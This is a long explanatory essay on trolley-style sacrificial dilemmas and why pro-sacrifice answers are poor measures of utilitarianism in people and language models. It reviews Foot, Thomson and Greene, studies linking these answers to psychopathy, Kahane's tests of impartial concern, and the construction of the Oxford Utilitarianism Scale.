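# Sacrificial dilemmas as measures of utilitarian commitment in humans and language models

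## What sacrificial dilemmas ask and why the answers were called utilitarian or deontological

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one person is the only way to save a greater number. The best-known examples involve a runaway trolley. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the late 1960s, and psychologists have used them as their main tool for studying moral judgment since about 2001. Researchers now put the same cases to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have usually called an answer "utilitarian" if it accepts the sacrifice and "deontological" if it rejects it, after two rival kinds of moral theory. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that these labels are misleading, because someone who accepts the sacrifice may simply be more tolerant of harm and may care no more than anyone else about the good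 of all. "Pro-sacrifice" is a safer label than "utilitarian" because it doesn't imply a commitment to utilitarianism.

### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large man. The only way to stop the trolley is to push the man in front of it, which will kill him and save the five. Both cases involve sacrificing one person to save five, but people respond to them differently.

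Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, gathered answers from about 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website. Of those who judged the switch case, 89% thought it permissible to turn the train, while only 11% of those who judged the footbridge case thought it permissible to shove the man. The researchers also wrote two cases in which someone throws a switch and the train hits one person. These cases differ only in whether hitting him is the means of saving the five or a side effect. The harm was acceptable to 56% as a means and to 72% as a side effect. Using a person as a means does bother people, but the gap here was 16 points, against 78 for the original pair, so something else about the shove, perhaps the physical contact, must explain much of the larger gap. Most subjects could not give a justification that fitted their own pattern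 of answers, which makes it doubtful that they were applying a moral theory.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses and found that acceptance averaged 81% for the switch and 51% for the footbridge. The footbridge result does not fit the usual summary that people accept the switch and reject the push. The participants were volunteers on a popular website, perhaps a third of them young, college-educated men, and they were asked what the man at the scene *should* do, whereas Hauser and colleagues had asked what was permissible. The two footbridge figures are therefore hard to compare. The order of the cases is much better established than the acceptance rates. Respondents in all 42 countries accepted the switch more than the push, and the review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a separate study that found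 the same order in all of its 45 countries.

### What Foot and Thomson wanted to explain

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) introduced the trolley problem to philosophy. The essay examines a doctrine associated with Catholic ethics, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at that harm as an end or as a means. Foot compared two cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. In the other, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases set one life against five, yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most of us are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

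According to the doctrine of double effect, the cases differ because the judge needs his victim's death and the driver does not. Foot came to prefer a different explanation, that we have negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them, and that the negative duties are in general stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help others. Foot's test case was a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but only by releasing lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. His death would be only a side effect, so double effect gives no reason to object, yet making the gas seems wrong.

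Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander, which creates a problem for Foot's account. A driver who does nothing kills five people, but a bystander who does nothing lets them die. The bystander therefore chooses between killing one and letting five die, and a strict ranking of injury above failure to help would forbid him to throw the switch. Thomson thought he may throw it. She also thought that nobody may push the man off the footbridge, and everyone she had asked agreed. She proposed that the bystander may act because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and throwing a switch does not in itself violate anyone's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt. Thomson drew on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights "trump" utilities, meaning that greater total utility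 is not enough to justify infringing a right.

Both essays belong to a dispute among people who already believe that the number of lives saved does not always decide what is right. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, stresses this history, which matters for interpreting the data. A utilitarian has no trolley problem, since he throws the switch and pushes the man for the same reason. The puzzle exists only for someone who wants to accept the switch and reject the push. Thomson accepts the switch while defending rights, yet later researchers would score that answer as utilitarian.

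### What utilitarianism and deontology are

According to classical utilitarianism, the view of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, we should always do whatever produces the greatest total well-being. Kahane and colleagues divide this view into two parts. The first, which they call impartial beneficence, is the aim of promoting everyone's well-being, counting strangers' as equal to our own or our children's, even at great personal sacrifice. This aim is far more demanding than ordinary kindness. Many committed donors pledge 10% of their income, which at a British median salary of around £27,000 comes to £2,700 a year, about 16 times the median gift of £168. A strict utilitarian would arguably ask for much more than 10%.

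The other part is that there are no constraints on means. Rules against lying, breaking promises or killing are useful as long as they lead to better outcomes, and we should break them when they do not. Instrumental harm, the willingness to accept harming innocent people for a better overall outcome, is only one piece of this, though the most shocking.

Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. Many deontologists think that a rule against harming gives way once the stakes are high enough, though they disagree about where that point lies. Readers tend to assume that deontologists must treat every rule as absolute because the famous example is Immanuel Kant, who held that lying is wrong even to prevent a murder. Kahane expects that most people would push the man to save a thousand. If so, a person who pushes him to save five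 may still accept the same rule against harming as everyone else and have a lower threshold for breaking it.

### How the labels became attached

Joshua Greene did the most to establish these labels in psychology. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and four co-authors (2001) gave 60 dilemmas to two groups of nine people in a brain scanner. "Personal" moral dilemmas, such as the footbridge, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than "impersonal" ones, such as the switch, and people who called a personal harm "appropriate" took longer to answer than those who called it "inappropriate". Greene's explanation was that the thought of pushing someone triggers an emotional response, which a minority of people then override. In the following years, he and his colleagues called approval of the harm "utilitarian" and linked it to slow, effortful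 reasoning; they called disapproval "deontological" and linked it to quick feeling. In a later essay, *The secret joke of Kant's soul*, Greene extended the claim from people's answers to moral theories. He argued that deontological philosophy is largely a rationalization of emotional responses, while consequentialism (the family of outcome-based views that includes utilitarianism) is more likely to involve genuine moral reasoning.

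Some of this evidence turned out to be weak. The 2001 dilemmas included one about murdering an annoying architect, which no utilitarian would recommend, and Greene later accepted that quick condemnations of cases like that had produced the difference in response times. Later studies often kept only the dilemmas on which people disagree. This excluded the architect case, but also Thomson's case of a surgeon who could cut up one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. Almost everyone condemns the surgeon, so the case sets utilitarianism against common opinion more sharply than any trolley case does. Kahane also objects to the link with reasoning, because it takes no effort to see that five is more than one. If people do work hard before saying yes, they are more likely weighing a duty not to harm against a duty to rescue, which a utilitarian does not recognise as a conflict.

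Utilitarianism *requires* us to turn the trolley, but participants in most studies judge only whether turning it is acceptable. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, asked some participants whether turning it was acceptable and others whether it was required. In the switch case, 70% called it acceptable and only 36% called it required. Participants were not generally reluctant to call an action required, since 92% of another group did so when the side track was empty. When there was one person on each track, only 28% found turning the trolley acceptable, although a utilitarian should consider the two deaths equally bad. The samples were small, about 50 people per question, but the differences are large. Even in the switch case, approval seems to reflect a belief that rescue is permitted more than a commitment to maximizing anything.

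### Four outlooks and one question

Someone can accept one part of utilitarianism without the other, so the table shows how four simplified characters with different outlooks would answer three questions. The second question is the footbridge dilemma again, except that the person deciding whether to push will also die unless he pushes.

| Outlook | Push the man to save five strangers? | Push him to save five strangers and oneself? | Give away much of one's income to help distant strangers? |
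|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes, and refusing would be wrong | Yes, for the same reason; one's own life counts as one of six | Yes, if that does the most good |
| Egoist, who cares only about himself | Yes or no; he has no stake in it | Yes | No |
| Impartial person who accepts constraints | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary partial person | Often no, sometimes yes | More likely yes than in the plain case | No, though a modest gift is good |

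We cannot tell a person's moral outlook from their answer to the plain footbridge question alone. Someone who says yes may be a utilitarian, an egoist who sees no reason to respect a rule that does nothing for him, or an ordinary person who accepts the rule but thinks five lives are enough to outweigh it. Someone who says no may give half her salary to strangers and believe that there are things one may not do to people, or she may give nothing. The same egoist might also say no, because on reflection he would rather stay out of prison.

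Adding the case in which the pusher saves himself helps only a little, because the utilitarian and the egoist both say yes. A change of answer between the two cases is informative. A utilitarian who pushes to save six lives also pushes to save five, so someone who pushes only when his own life is at stake is not reasoning as a utilitarian. Kahane cites studies in which ordinary people shift in this direction. The question about income is more useful, because it separates the two impartial characters from the other two, and the footbridge case then separates the impartial characters from each other. Identifying a utilitarian therefore requires both answers, and sacrificial dilemmas provide only one of them.

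The distinction between the two parts matters because they may not go together in practice. Surveys that Kahane's group published in 2015 suggested that people who accept the sacrifice do not also tend to be impartial. The group therefore built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a nine-item questionnaire that scores the two parts separately.

### Putting the question to a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With this training alone, it continues whatever text it is given, including arguments about trolley problems. Developers then train it further. Instruction training uses examples and ratings of answers to make it respond helpfully to requests, and safety training makes it decline dangerous requests and handle subjects such as violence with caution. A reasoning model is also trained to write out extended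 intermediate reasoning before it answers. If Greene is right about people, such models might give more pro-sacrifice answers, though this assumes that written reasoning works in a model as deliberation does in a person.

Safety training also produces refusals, which were rare in the human studies. A model asked about the footbridge may reply that it cannot make such a choice, which is different from answering that pushing the man is wrong. The model will look more deontological if researchers count its refusals as rejections of sacrifice than if they exclude them.

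Suppose a model does answer, and consistently says that pushing the man is wrong. Calling this pattern "apparent deontology" avoids presuming that a deontological principle produces it. The answers might reflect an impartial outlook that accepts constraints, or the partial morality of most of the people whose writing went into the training text. They might also come from safety training that discourages endorsing any killing, in which case they need not fit any row of the table. The human characters could not be distinguished by their footbridge answers, and a model's answers have more possible explanations, so its rejection of sacrifice does not by itself show which one is correct.

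## Surveys of people: what those who accept the sacrifice believe about other moral questions

If people accept the sacrifice because they care equally about everyone, their answers to other moral questions should reflect that. For instance, they should be more willing than most people to give money to distant strangers and less inclined to favour themselves. Psychologists have tested this by giving the same people both sacrificial dilemmas and questionnaires about their character and moral views. The results count against treating acceptance of the sacrifice as a sign of impartial concern. There is weaker support for the common conclusion that people who accept the sacrifice are callous.

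### Psychopathy and the pro-sacrifice answer

Some researchers treat accepting the sacrifice as the correct answer and rejecting it as an error of judgment. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) asked what sort of people give the "correct" answer. They gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas, most with one life set against five, and three personality questionnaires. One measured psychopathy as a trait that varies across the general population (callousness, low empathy and thrill-seeking), not as a clinical diagnosis. A typical item was "I like to see fist-fights". Another measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people, and the third measured the feeling that life is meaningless.

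Students who scored higher on psychopathy (a correlation of .38), Machiavellianism (.35) or meaninglessness (.21) were more willing to sacrifice someone, and only the high scorers, a minority of the students, favoured the sacrifice overall. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other, which here is between about 4% and 14%. If two scores follow bell curves and correlate at .3 (9% shared variation), about 60% of the people who are above average on one are above average on the other, compared with 50% by chance. Such a link is real and quite typical of personality research, but one of a person's scores is a very poor guide to the other.

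The correlation with psychopathy also varies with the type of dilemma. In nine of the 14, the respondent is one of the people who will die if nobody acts. In one of these, terrorists will kill a whole group of hostages unless the respondent executes a fellow hostage. The correlations for these nine ran from .21 to .37. For the other five, where acting saves only strangers, they ran from .06 to .22, with the footbridge at .20 and the switch at .16. Some of the overall link may therefore reflect a willingness to kill to survive, which is to be expected in people who score high on callousness.

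Bartels and Pizarro proposed that people reach the pro-sacrifice answer by at least two routes, careful deliberation and a weak aversion to causing death, and that answers to the dilemmas do not reveal which route someone took. They gave the example of a man who simply likes the idea of pushing someone off a bridge. He gives the same answer as a utilitarian, but nobody would call him one. They did not conclude that utilitarianism is false or that utilitarians are psychopaths. Because their survey did not measure concern for other people's welfare, it could not show whether anyone had reached the answer through careful deliberation.

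### Four tests of impartial concern

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, added those measures. They tested whether people who accept the sacrifice lean towards utilitarian views on other questions, without expecting them to follow the theory strictly. For example, such people might be more inclined than others to think that we should give *some* of our money to people in need. If people accept the sacrifice out of concern for the greater good, their acceptance should correlate positively with views like that. If they accept it only because they have a weak aversion to harming, there should be no correlation, and if they accept it because of a broader antisocial tendency, the correlation should be negative. The participants in all four studies were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's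 online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In Study 1, 194 people answered four dilemmas involving close physical harm, including the footbridge. They said whether one should perform the act and rated how wrong it would be. They also judged six cases of business wrongdoing, such as an executive padding his expenses, and filled in questionnaires on empathy and primary psychopathy, the callous and uncaring side of the trait. Pro-sacrifice answers correlated at .29 with primary psychopathy and at .25 with leniency about the business cases. The correlation with low empathy was weaker (.14) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

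Psychopathy could account for much of the link between the dilemmas and the business cases. It correlated at .29 with pro-sacrifice answers and at .58 with leniency, so it would produce a correlation of about .17 (.29 × .58) between the two even if they had nothing else in common. A partial correlation removes this contribution:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Here x is the pro-sacrifice answer, y is leniency and z is psychopathy. Putting in the three figures reduces the .25 to about .10, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 194 people. The corresponding link for the wrongness ratings fell from .31 to .16 and remained significant. So people who found the sacrifice less wrong were also slightly more lenient about fraud than their psychopathy scores would predict. As Kahane and colleagues acknowledged, a utilitarian has no special attachment to conventional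 rules, so this does not show that these people were far from utilitarianism.

Study 2 dealt with this problem by asking directly about generosity and self-interest. Its 283 participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus at work and said how much they would give anonymously to a charity for people in the developing world, with their employer doubling the gift. They rated how closely they identified with their community, their country and all of humanity. They also rated three forms of egoism: that people are motivated only by self-interest (psychological egoism), that acting against one's own interest is irrational (rational egoism), and that it is immoral (ethical egoism). A utilitarian should reject ethical egoism, and probably rational egoism too.

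Across eight dilemmas, pro-sacrifice answers correlated with psychopathy (.22), rational egoism (.16) and slightly smaller hypothetical donations (−.12). They did not correlate significantly with psychological egoism, ethical egoism or identification with humanity. Pro-sacrifice answers and donations shared little more than 1% of their variance, and the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for psychopathy.

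Among people with equal psychopathy scores, those who accept the sacrifice were also no more generous to charity than those who reject it. This is evidence against an obvious defence of the old interpretation, which is that some people who accept the sacrifice are callous and others are genuinely impartial. The callous ones would give little and might cancel out the generosity of the rest, leaving no overall correlation, but the link should then appear when equally callous people are compared. The control is limited by the questionnaire, however, because one self-report scale will not pick up every form of indifference to harm.

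Four of the eight dilemmas in Study 2 saved only other people. The other four also put the respondent's own life at stake, as when the only way to hide from murderous soldiers is to smother one's crying baby. Participants accepted the sacrifice more often when they benefited themselves. The average answer rose from 1.40 to 1.50, or from 40% to 50% acceptance if 1 meant no and 2 meant yes. An impartial judge has no reason to treat the two sets so differently. Kahane and colleagues argue that people high in psychopathy are especially sensitive to their own interest here, but in their data high and low scorers differed significantly in this sensitivity only when predicting what they would *actually do*, not when saying whether they endorsed the act or how wrong they thought it.

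Separating the two sets also weakens the evidence linking pro-sacrifice answers to egoism. In dilemmas where the respondent benefits, pro-sacrifice answers correlated at .19 with rational egoism and at −.18 with imagined donations. In dilemmas that save only strangers, the correlations were .09 and −.04, and neither was significant, though wrongness ratings still correlated with rational egoism at about .15. The plain footbridge question belongs to this second set, so Study 2 gives little reason to think that people who would push the stranger are stingier than anyone else.

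The 190 participants in Study 3 gave their opinions on real-world moral views taken from the writings of utilitarian philosophers such as Peter Singer. They said whether well-off Westerners have obligations to the poor abroad, whether people in great need in very poor countries should come before compatriots in lesser need, whether we should make sacrifices now for future generations, and whether it is wrong not to donate to help children in poor countries. Their answers were fairly consistent with one another and correlated at .49 with imagined donations, so the questions did measure something relevant. But the answers were unrelated to responses to the dilemmas, correlating at .01 with the yes-or-no answers and −.03 with the wrongness ratings.

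Psychopathy did not predict the dilemma answers in this study either. Kahane and colleagues call this surprising, and it counts against the view that callousness is the main reason people accept the sacrifice. The four studies used the same psychopathy questionnaire and very similar dilemmas. Apart from the self-benefiting set in Study 2, the dilemmas all involved harming one person for the sake of others. The correlation between psychopathy and finding the sacrifice less wrong was .32 in Study 1, .13 for the strangers-only dilemmas in Study 2, .05 in Study 3 and .32 in Study 4.

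### The "greater good" vignettes

Someone with utilitarian leanings might have answered no to the questions in Study 3 because they think foreign aid does not work, so Study 4 spelled out the consequences. Its 232 participants read seven "greater good" vignettes, in which one choice would clearly do more good. In one, a man can donate to a charity that will save a life in his own country or to one that will save more lives abroad. In others, someone buys a car or a new mobile phone when the money could help people in desperate need, or saves his own mother instead of an important peace negotiator. Participants rated how wrong it would be *not* to take the more beneficial option, and they rated the four sacrificial dilemmas in the same format.

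The two sets of ratings correlated at only −.04. A factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, put the four sacrificial dilemmas in one group and split the seven vignettes into two others. One had stories about giving things up for others, including money and meat, and the other had stories about favouring one's family or country. The two vignette groups correlated with each other at .35, as one would expect if both draw on some general impartiality. Their separation from the sacrificial dilemmas was incomplete, because the story about saving one's mother loaded almost as heavily on the sacrificial factor (.50) as on its own (.52).

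The family-and-country group also produced a small result in favour of the traditional reading. People who found the sacrifice less wrong were slightly more impartial towards family and compatriots. The correlation was .16, but it fell to .11 and was no longer significant when psychopathy was held constant. Participants high in psychopathy were more willing to put the greater good before family and country, but less willing to make sacrifices of their own. Kahane and colleagues suggest that these participants have weaker personal attachments. If so, indifference to the people involved can explain answers that look impartial in a vignette about family, as it can explain answers that look utilitarian in the footbridge case.

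Participants could also donate up to a dollar of their bonus pay to charities working on disease and poverty in poor countries. The researchers had predicted that people who accepted the sacrifice would give less and that people who gave more impartial answers to the vignettes would give more. Donations did not correlate significantly with answers to the dilemmas or the vignettes, or with psychopathy. The researchers note that 41% gave nothing and that the sums may have seemed too small to matter, which makes the null result hard to use as evidence for either side. The failure to predict donations also cannot count against the footbridge case in particular, because answers to the vignettes did not predict them either.

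The table lists the main tests of impartial concern, with signs set so that a positive number means people who accept the sacrifice are more impartial than others.

| Study | Measure of impartial concern | Correlation with accepting the sacrifice | With psychopathy held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Amount of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | −.12 | −.07 |
| 2 | Identification with all humanity | −.10 | −.05 |
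| 3 | Utilitarian views about real-world issues | .03 | −.02 |
| 4 | Seven "greater good" vignettes | .04 | .07 |

Only the −.12 is statistically significant, and none of the four holds up as a significant link in either direction after the control.

### How well the psychopathy link replicates

Other studies of the link with psychopathy have produced very uneven results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 17 samples of people who had answered sacrificial dilemmas and found an average correlation of .16, or under 3% of shared variance. For "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge, where the callousness explanation should work best, the average was .06 and not significant. Unpublished studies, counting both dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning, averaged .03, against .18 for published ones. That difference narrowly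 missed significance, but it suggests the published record may exaggerate the link.

Marshall and colleagues seem to have entered one correlation with the wrong sign, which lowers their average. They list Study 4 of the 2015 paper at −.33, as if the more psychopathic participants had been less willing to accept the sacrifice. But that study measured how wrong people found the act, so the negative correlation means that they were more willing. The link would still be small with the sign reversed. If each sample carries roughly equal weight, the overall average would rise from .16 to about .20, and the average for personal dilemmas would rise from .06 to about .12, assuming the study was counted there.

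The correlation also varies with the questionnaire. It averaged .30 in four samples that used the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, the source of Bartels and Pizarro's items. It averaged only .06 in eight that used the Levenson scale, which Kahane's group preferred, though these include the sample with the apparent sign error. Studies of prisoners are inconclusive. One found a correlation of .33 in a sample of 48 men, and another found .02 in a sample of 32. Bartels and Pizarro suspected that offenders with a diagnosis have reasons to answer as they think a normal person would.

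*An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017) found one of the weaker links between psychopathy and accepting harm. Among 191 undergraduates, the callous side of psychopathy correlated at .05 with accepting harm in personal dilemmas and at −.04 in impersonal ones. The only significant correlation was .15, between the impulsive side and accepting harm in personal dilemmas. But answers to different dilemmas were only weakly related in this sample, with a reliability of .43 for the personal set, where researchers usually want at least .70. A score this unreliable will correlate weakly with everything, so the study is poor evidence that no link exists. In a Chinese sample, *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* found significant but small correlations, of .12 for psychopathy overall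 and .09 for its callous side. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* reports that some studies find the link only for the callous side, others only for the impulsive side, and one for both.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from which question participants answer. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave 102 students ten dilemmas and asked both "Would you do it?" and "Is it acceptable?". Psychopathic traits predicted more pro-sacrifice answers to the first question but not to the second. Similarly, in Study 2 of the 2015 paper, psychopathy correlated more strongly with predicting that one would perform the act (.37) than with saying that one should (.22). Bartels and Pizarro had asked "would you", which may be why their .38 is among the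 highest figures in the literature. Someone who says he would push the man is partly describing his own nerve, and a callous person can be confident that he could do it without having any unusual view about whether it is right.

The review *Beyond Trolleyology* nonetheless counts the link between psychopathy and accepting the sacrifice as well replicated. It explains the link using studies that estimate concern for consequences separately from concern for moral norms. These studies consistently find that people high in psychopathy care less about the norms. In several samples, but not all, they also care less about the consequences. So even where psychopathy does make people more likely to accept the sacrifice, the reason does not seem to be a stronger wish to save the five.

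### Callousness and the absence of impartial concern

The surveys suggest that callous people are somewhat more likely to accept the sacrifice, but they have also been used to support the stronger claim that pro-sacrifice answers express antisocial attitudes. Kahane and colleagues come close to this claim when they say that such answers are often driven by an outlook opposed to utilitarian ethics, and when they joke that research on utilitarian decisions may really have been studying egoism. The evidence is too weak to support it. Psychopathy shares less than 10% of its variance with the dilemma answers in most samples and close to none in some. The link with rational egoism is weaker still and comes mainly from dilemmas in which the respondent's own life is at stake. About 40% of the answers in the strangers-only dilemmas of Study 2 were pro-sacrifice, which is far too many for callousness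 to be the usual explanation, so accepting the sacrifice is poor evidence that someone is callous.

The evidence is much stronger for the weaker claim that pro-sacrifice answers do not indicate impartial concern for everyone's good. This claim rests on several measures, does not depend on the psychopathy link, and holds in Study 3, where that link was missing. The researchers concede that a null result can come from too small a sample. But with about 200 people, the margin of error around a correlation near zero is roughly .14 either way, so the results of Studies 3 and 4 are compatible with a positive correlation of at most about .17, or perhaps a little more once we allow for imprecise questionnaires. A correlation of that size is too weak for the footbridge case to serve as a test of impartiality.

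The rating scales in Study 4 could have hidden a modest link. A high wrongness rating counts against utilitarianism in the sacrificial dilemmas but for it in the vignettes. Someone who judges everything harshly will rate both pushing the man and buying the phone as very wrong, which makes people who reject the sacrifice look more impartial and would mask a small positive correlation. Study 3's yes-or-no answers are less prone to this problem, and they also showed no link. Conway, Greene and colleagues later made a different objection, that a single dilemma score combines concern for outcomes with willingness to harm, so each may hide the other.

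If most people who accept the sacrifice are neither egoists nor budding utilitarians, their answers need another explanation. Kahane thinks that they accept the ordinary rule against harming but have a lower threshold for breaking it. They believe that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, but Kantians believe this too, and it doesn't require a commitment to maximizing anything. People who would push the man may agree with those who would refuse about nearly everything in ethics except this one hard case.

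Kahane supports this with the pattern of people's answers. Very few participants accept the sacrifice in every dilemma. Most accept it in some and reject it in others, as we would expect if they weigh the rule against harming each time, but not if they have given it up. A real maximizer should also be willing to kill one person to save two, or fifty to save fifty-one, and he doubts that more than a handful of people would agree to that. He gives no survey figures for those cases, so this is a guess, though a very plausible one. There is firmer evidence that people who say yes don't count lives impartially. Earlier studies found that acceptance varies with whether the people involved are compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers, and, in one study, black or white.

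He also denies that giving up the rule against harming would be a step towards utilitarianism. Liberals reject traditional rules about purity, and socialists reject many rules about property, but this doesn't make them utilitarians. A utilitarian rejects *every* rule that stands in the way of the best outcome. Kahane and colleagues compare the mistake to calling someone an atheist because he eats pork, even though most Christians also reject the religious ban on pork.

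This argument works against the label "utilitarian" more than against the dilemmas. Some of the people who say yes may really be thinking about the greater good while they consider the trolley, and the surveys cannot rule that out because they only compare answers across topics. Kahane replies that psychologists speak of a "utilitarian bias" or a "utilitarian" style of decision-making, which implies a tendency that carries over from one topic to another. The surveys found no such tendency.

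Kahane and colleagues also speculate that the two halves of utilitarianism, accepting the sacrifice and caring impartially, may conflict in ordinary people. An unsentimental person finds it easy to dismiss the feeling that one must not push the man and may just as easily dismiss a stranger's claim on his income, while a person moved by the suffering of strangers may be especially unwilling to push. If this were generally true, the two halves should correlate negatively, but the correlations in the table are close to zero once psychopathy is held constant. The main measure of impartial concern also changed from one study to the next, which makes the results hard to compare. In 2018 the group published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which gave researchers a single standard questionnaire.

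## The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale: construction, scores and objections

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale consists of nine short statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are meant to measure impartial beneficence and four instrumental harm. Kahane and colleagues started with a much longer list, covering many points on which utilitarians disagree with ordinary morality, and used people's answers to find which statements grouped together. Among ordinary people, answers to the two sets were almost unrelated, so someone's willingness to accept harm is a very poor guide to how strongly they endorse impartial beneficence. That result has held up fairly well in other samples, but it is much less certain that the five beneficence statements measure impartiality.

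### From 94 statements to nine

The researchers first collected more than 200 items that psychologists had used, and found that most were versions of the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Because a scale built from these alone would have repeated the problem they wanted to solve, they also searched the philosophical literature for points on which utilitarians and their critics disagree, such as whether we may favour our own families. After they removed duplicates and confusing wording, 94 statements remained.

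Eleven moral philosophers then reviewed the list. They included both well-known utilitarians such as Peter Singer and philosophers who reject outcome-based ethics altogether. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement would separate utilitarian from non-utilitarian views, and commented on the wording. The statements the researchers kept averaged 3.52, and those they dropped averaged 2.96. The gap is modest because the researchers relied more on the comments than on the ratings, and often rewrote a weak statement instead of dropping it. They gave the 77 remaining statements to 960 people on Mechanical Turk.

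Kahane and colleagues then used factor analysis, as they had with the dilemmas and vignettes in 2015, to sort the statements into groups, or factors. Each statement has a loading on each factor, which is roughly like a correlation between the answers to that statement and whatever the group has in common. They removed statements that loaded below .30 on every factor and repeated the analysis, ten times in all, until they had 35 statements in four groups.

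Two of the groups were impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. The others concerned traditional morality (for instance, whether some sexual acts are wrong even if they harm nobody) and whether we may lie or break promises to do good. Kahane and colleagues left both out because many people who reject strict traditional rules, such as libertarians, are far from utilitarian, and hardly anyone thinks that lying is never permitted. The scale therefore covers only part of the utilitarian view that there are no constraints on means. Someone could score high on instrumental harm and still refuse to tell a lie for the greater good.

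The researchers then shortened the two remaining groups of statements using confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how closely a proposed grouping reproduces the correlations in the data. They cut statements that weakened the fit, duplicated a better statement, or seemed less central to utilitarianism. The final nine statements fitted two factors well, both in the original sample and in a new sample of 282 people.

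### The nine items and a worked example

The table paraphrases the statements and adds the answers of an imaginary respondent, Anna.

| Subscale | Statement | Anna's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial beneficence | We should care equally about everyone in the world and not favour those close to us | 6 |
| Impartial beneficence | We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, since one is enough for us | 4 |
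| Impartial beneficence | If losing a leg is the only way to save a life in an emergency, we must lose it | 5 |
| Impartial beneficence | Not helping a person is as wrong as harming them | 4 |
| Impartial beneficence | It is wrong to keep money we don't need if an effective cause could do a lot of good with it | 6 |
| Instrumental harm | It is right to harm an innocent person if several others can only be helped that way | 2 |
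| Instrumental harm | A short period of political oppression is justified if nothing else will secure people's well-being | 1 |
| Instrumental harm | We may torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds | 3 |
| Instrumental harm | Innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage so that more can live | 4 |

A subscale score is the average of its items. Anna scores 25/5 = 5.0 on impartial beneficence and 10/4 = 2.5 on instrumental harm. In the sample of 282 people the averages were 3.65 and 3.31, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 for each, so Anna is well above average on beneficence and somewhat below average on harm. Her average over all nine items is 35/9, or about 3.9, which is a little above the lay average of 3.50 and makes her look mildly utilitarian. But someone with almost the opposite outlook, who averages 3 on beneficence and 5 on harm, also has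 35 points. Kahane and colleagues therefore recommend giving priority to the subscale scores.

Agreement raises the score on every item, so people who tend to agree with statements regardless of their content will score higher on both subscales. This tendency alone could produce a small positive correlation between the subscales.

Few of the 282 respondents came close to being utilitarians. Only 16% averaged 5 or more on impartial beneficence, 5% on instrumental harm, and 4% across all nine items. The researchers also split the sample at the midpoint of each subscale and named the resulting groups for convenience.

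| | Low instrumental harm | High instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High impartial beneficence** | 67 "impartials" | 50 "utilitarians" |
| **Low impartial beneficence** | 118 "deontologists" | 47 "instrumentalists" |

If the two subscales were unrelated, chance alone would produce about 40 "utilitarians", only slightly fewer than the 50 observed. The group names also overstate people's commitments. To count as a "utilitarian", someone needed only to lean towards agreement on both subscales. The 118 "deontologists" mostly disagreed with both sets of statements, as would an ordinary person who puts family first and dislikes the idea of torture, so their answers show apparent deontology at most. Kahane and colleagues warn against treating the names as firm categories. The group sizes also imply that 41% of the sample scored high on beneficence and 34% on harm, whereas the paper elsewhere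 reports 35% and 24% above the midpoint. Perhaps the high groups included people who scored exactly 4.

### Why the philosophers matter

The two subscales correlated at .14 in the sample of 282. In the earlier sample of 960, the correlation was .04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kahane and colleagues also gave the scale to 81 people working in moral philosophy, just over half of them graduate students, and found a correlation of .75. The two scores therefore share about 56% of their variation among the philosophers and about 2% among the 282 lay people.

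This contrast is central to what the group calls the two-dimensional model of utilitarian psychology. The philosophers' answers make it unlikely that the correlation was weak in lay people only because the researchers had combined two unrelated questionnaires or written poor statements for one of them. Philosophers who called themselves utilitarian tended to agree with both sets of statements, and those furthest from utilitarianism tended to reject both. Their ratings of how utilitarian they were correlated at .73 with impartial beneficence and at .69 with instrumental harm. So the statements do belong to a single theory, and people who know it tend to accept or reject it as a whole. Most people have no such theory and can hold either half without the other. Researchers who inferred a general utilitarian outlook from answers to the footbridge case were relying on the two halves going together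 in ordinary people.

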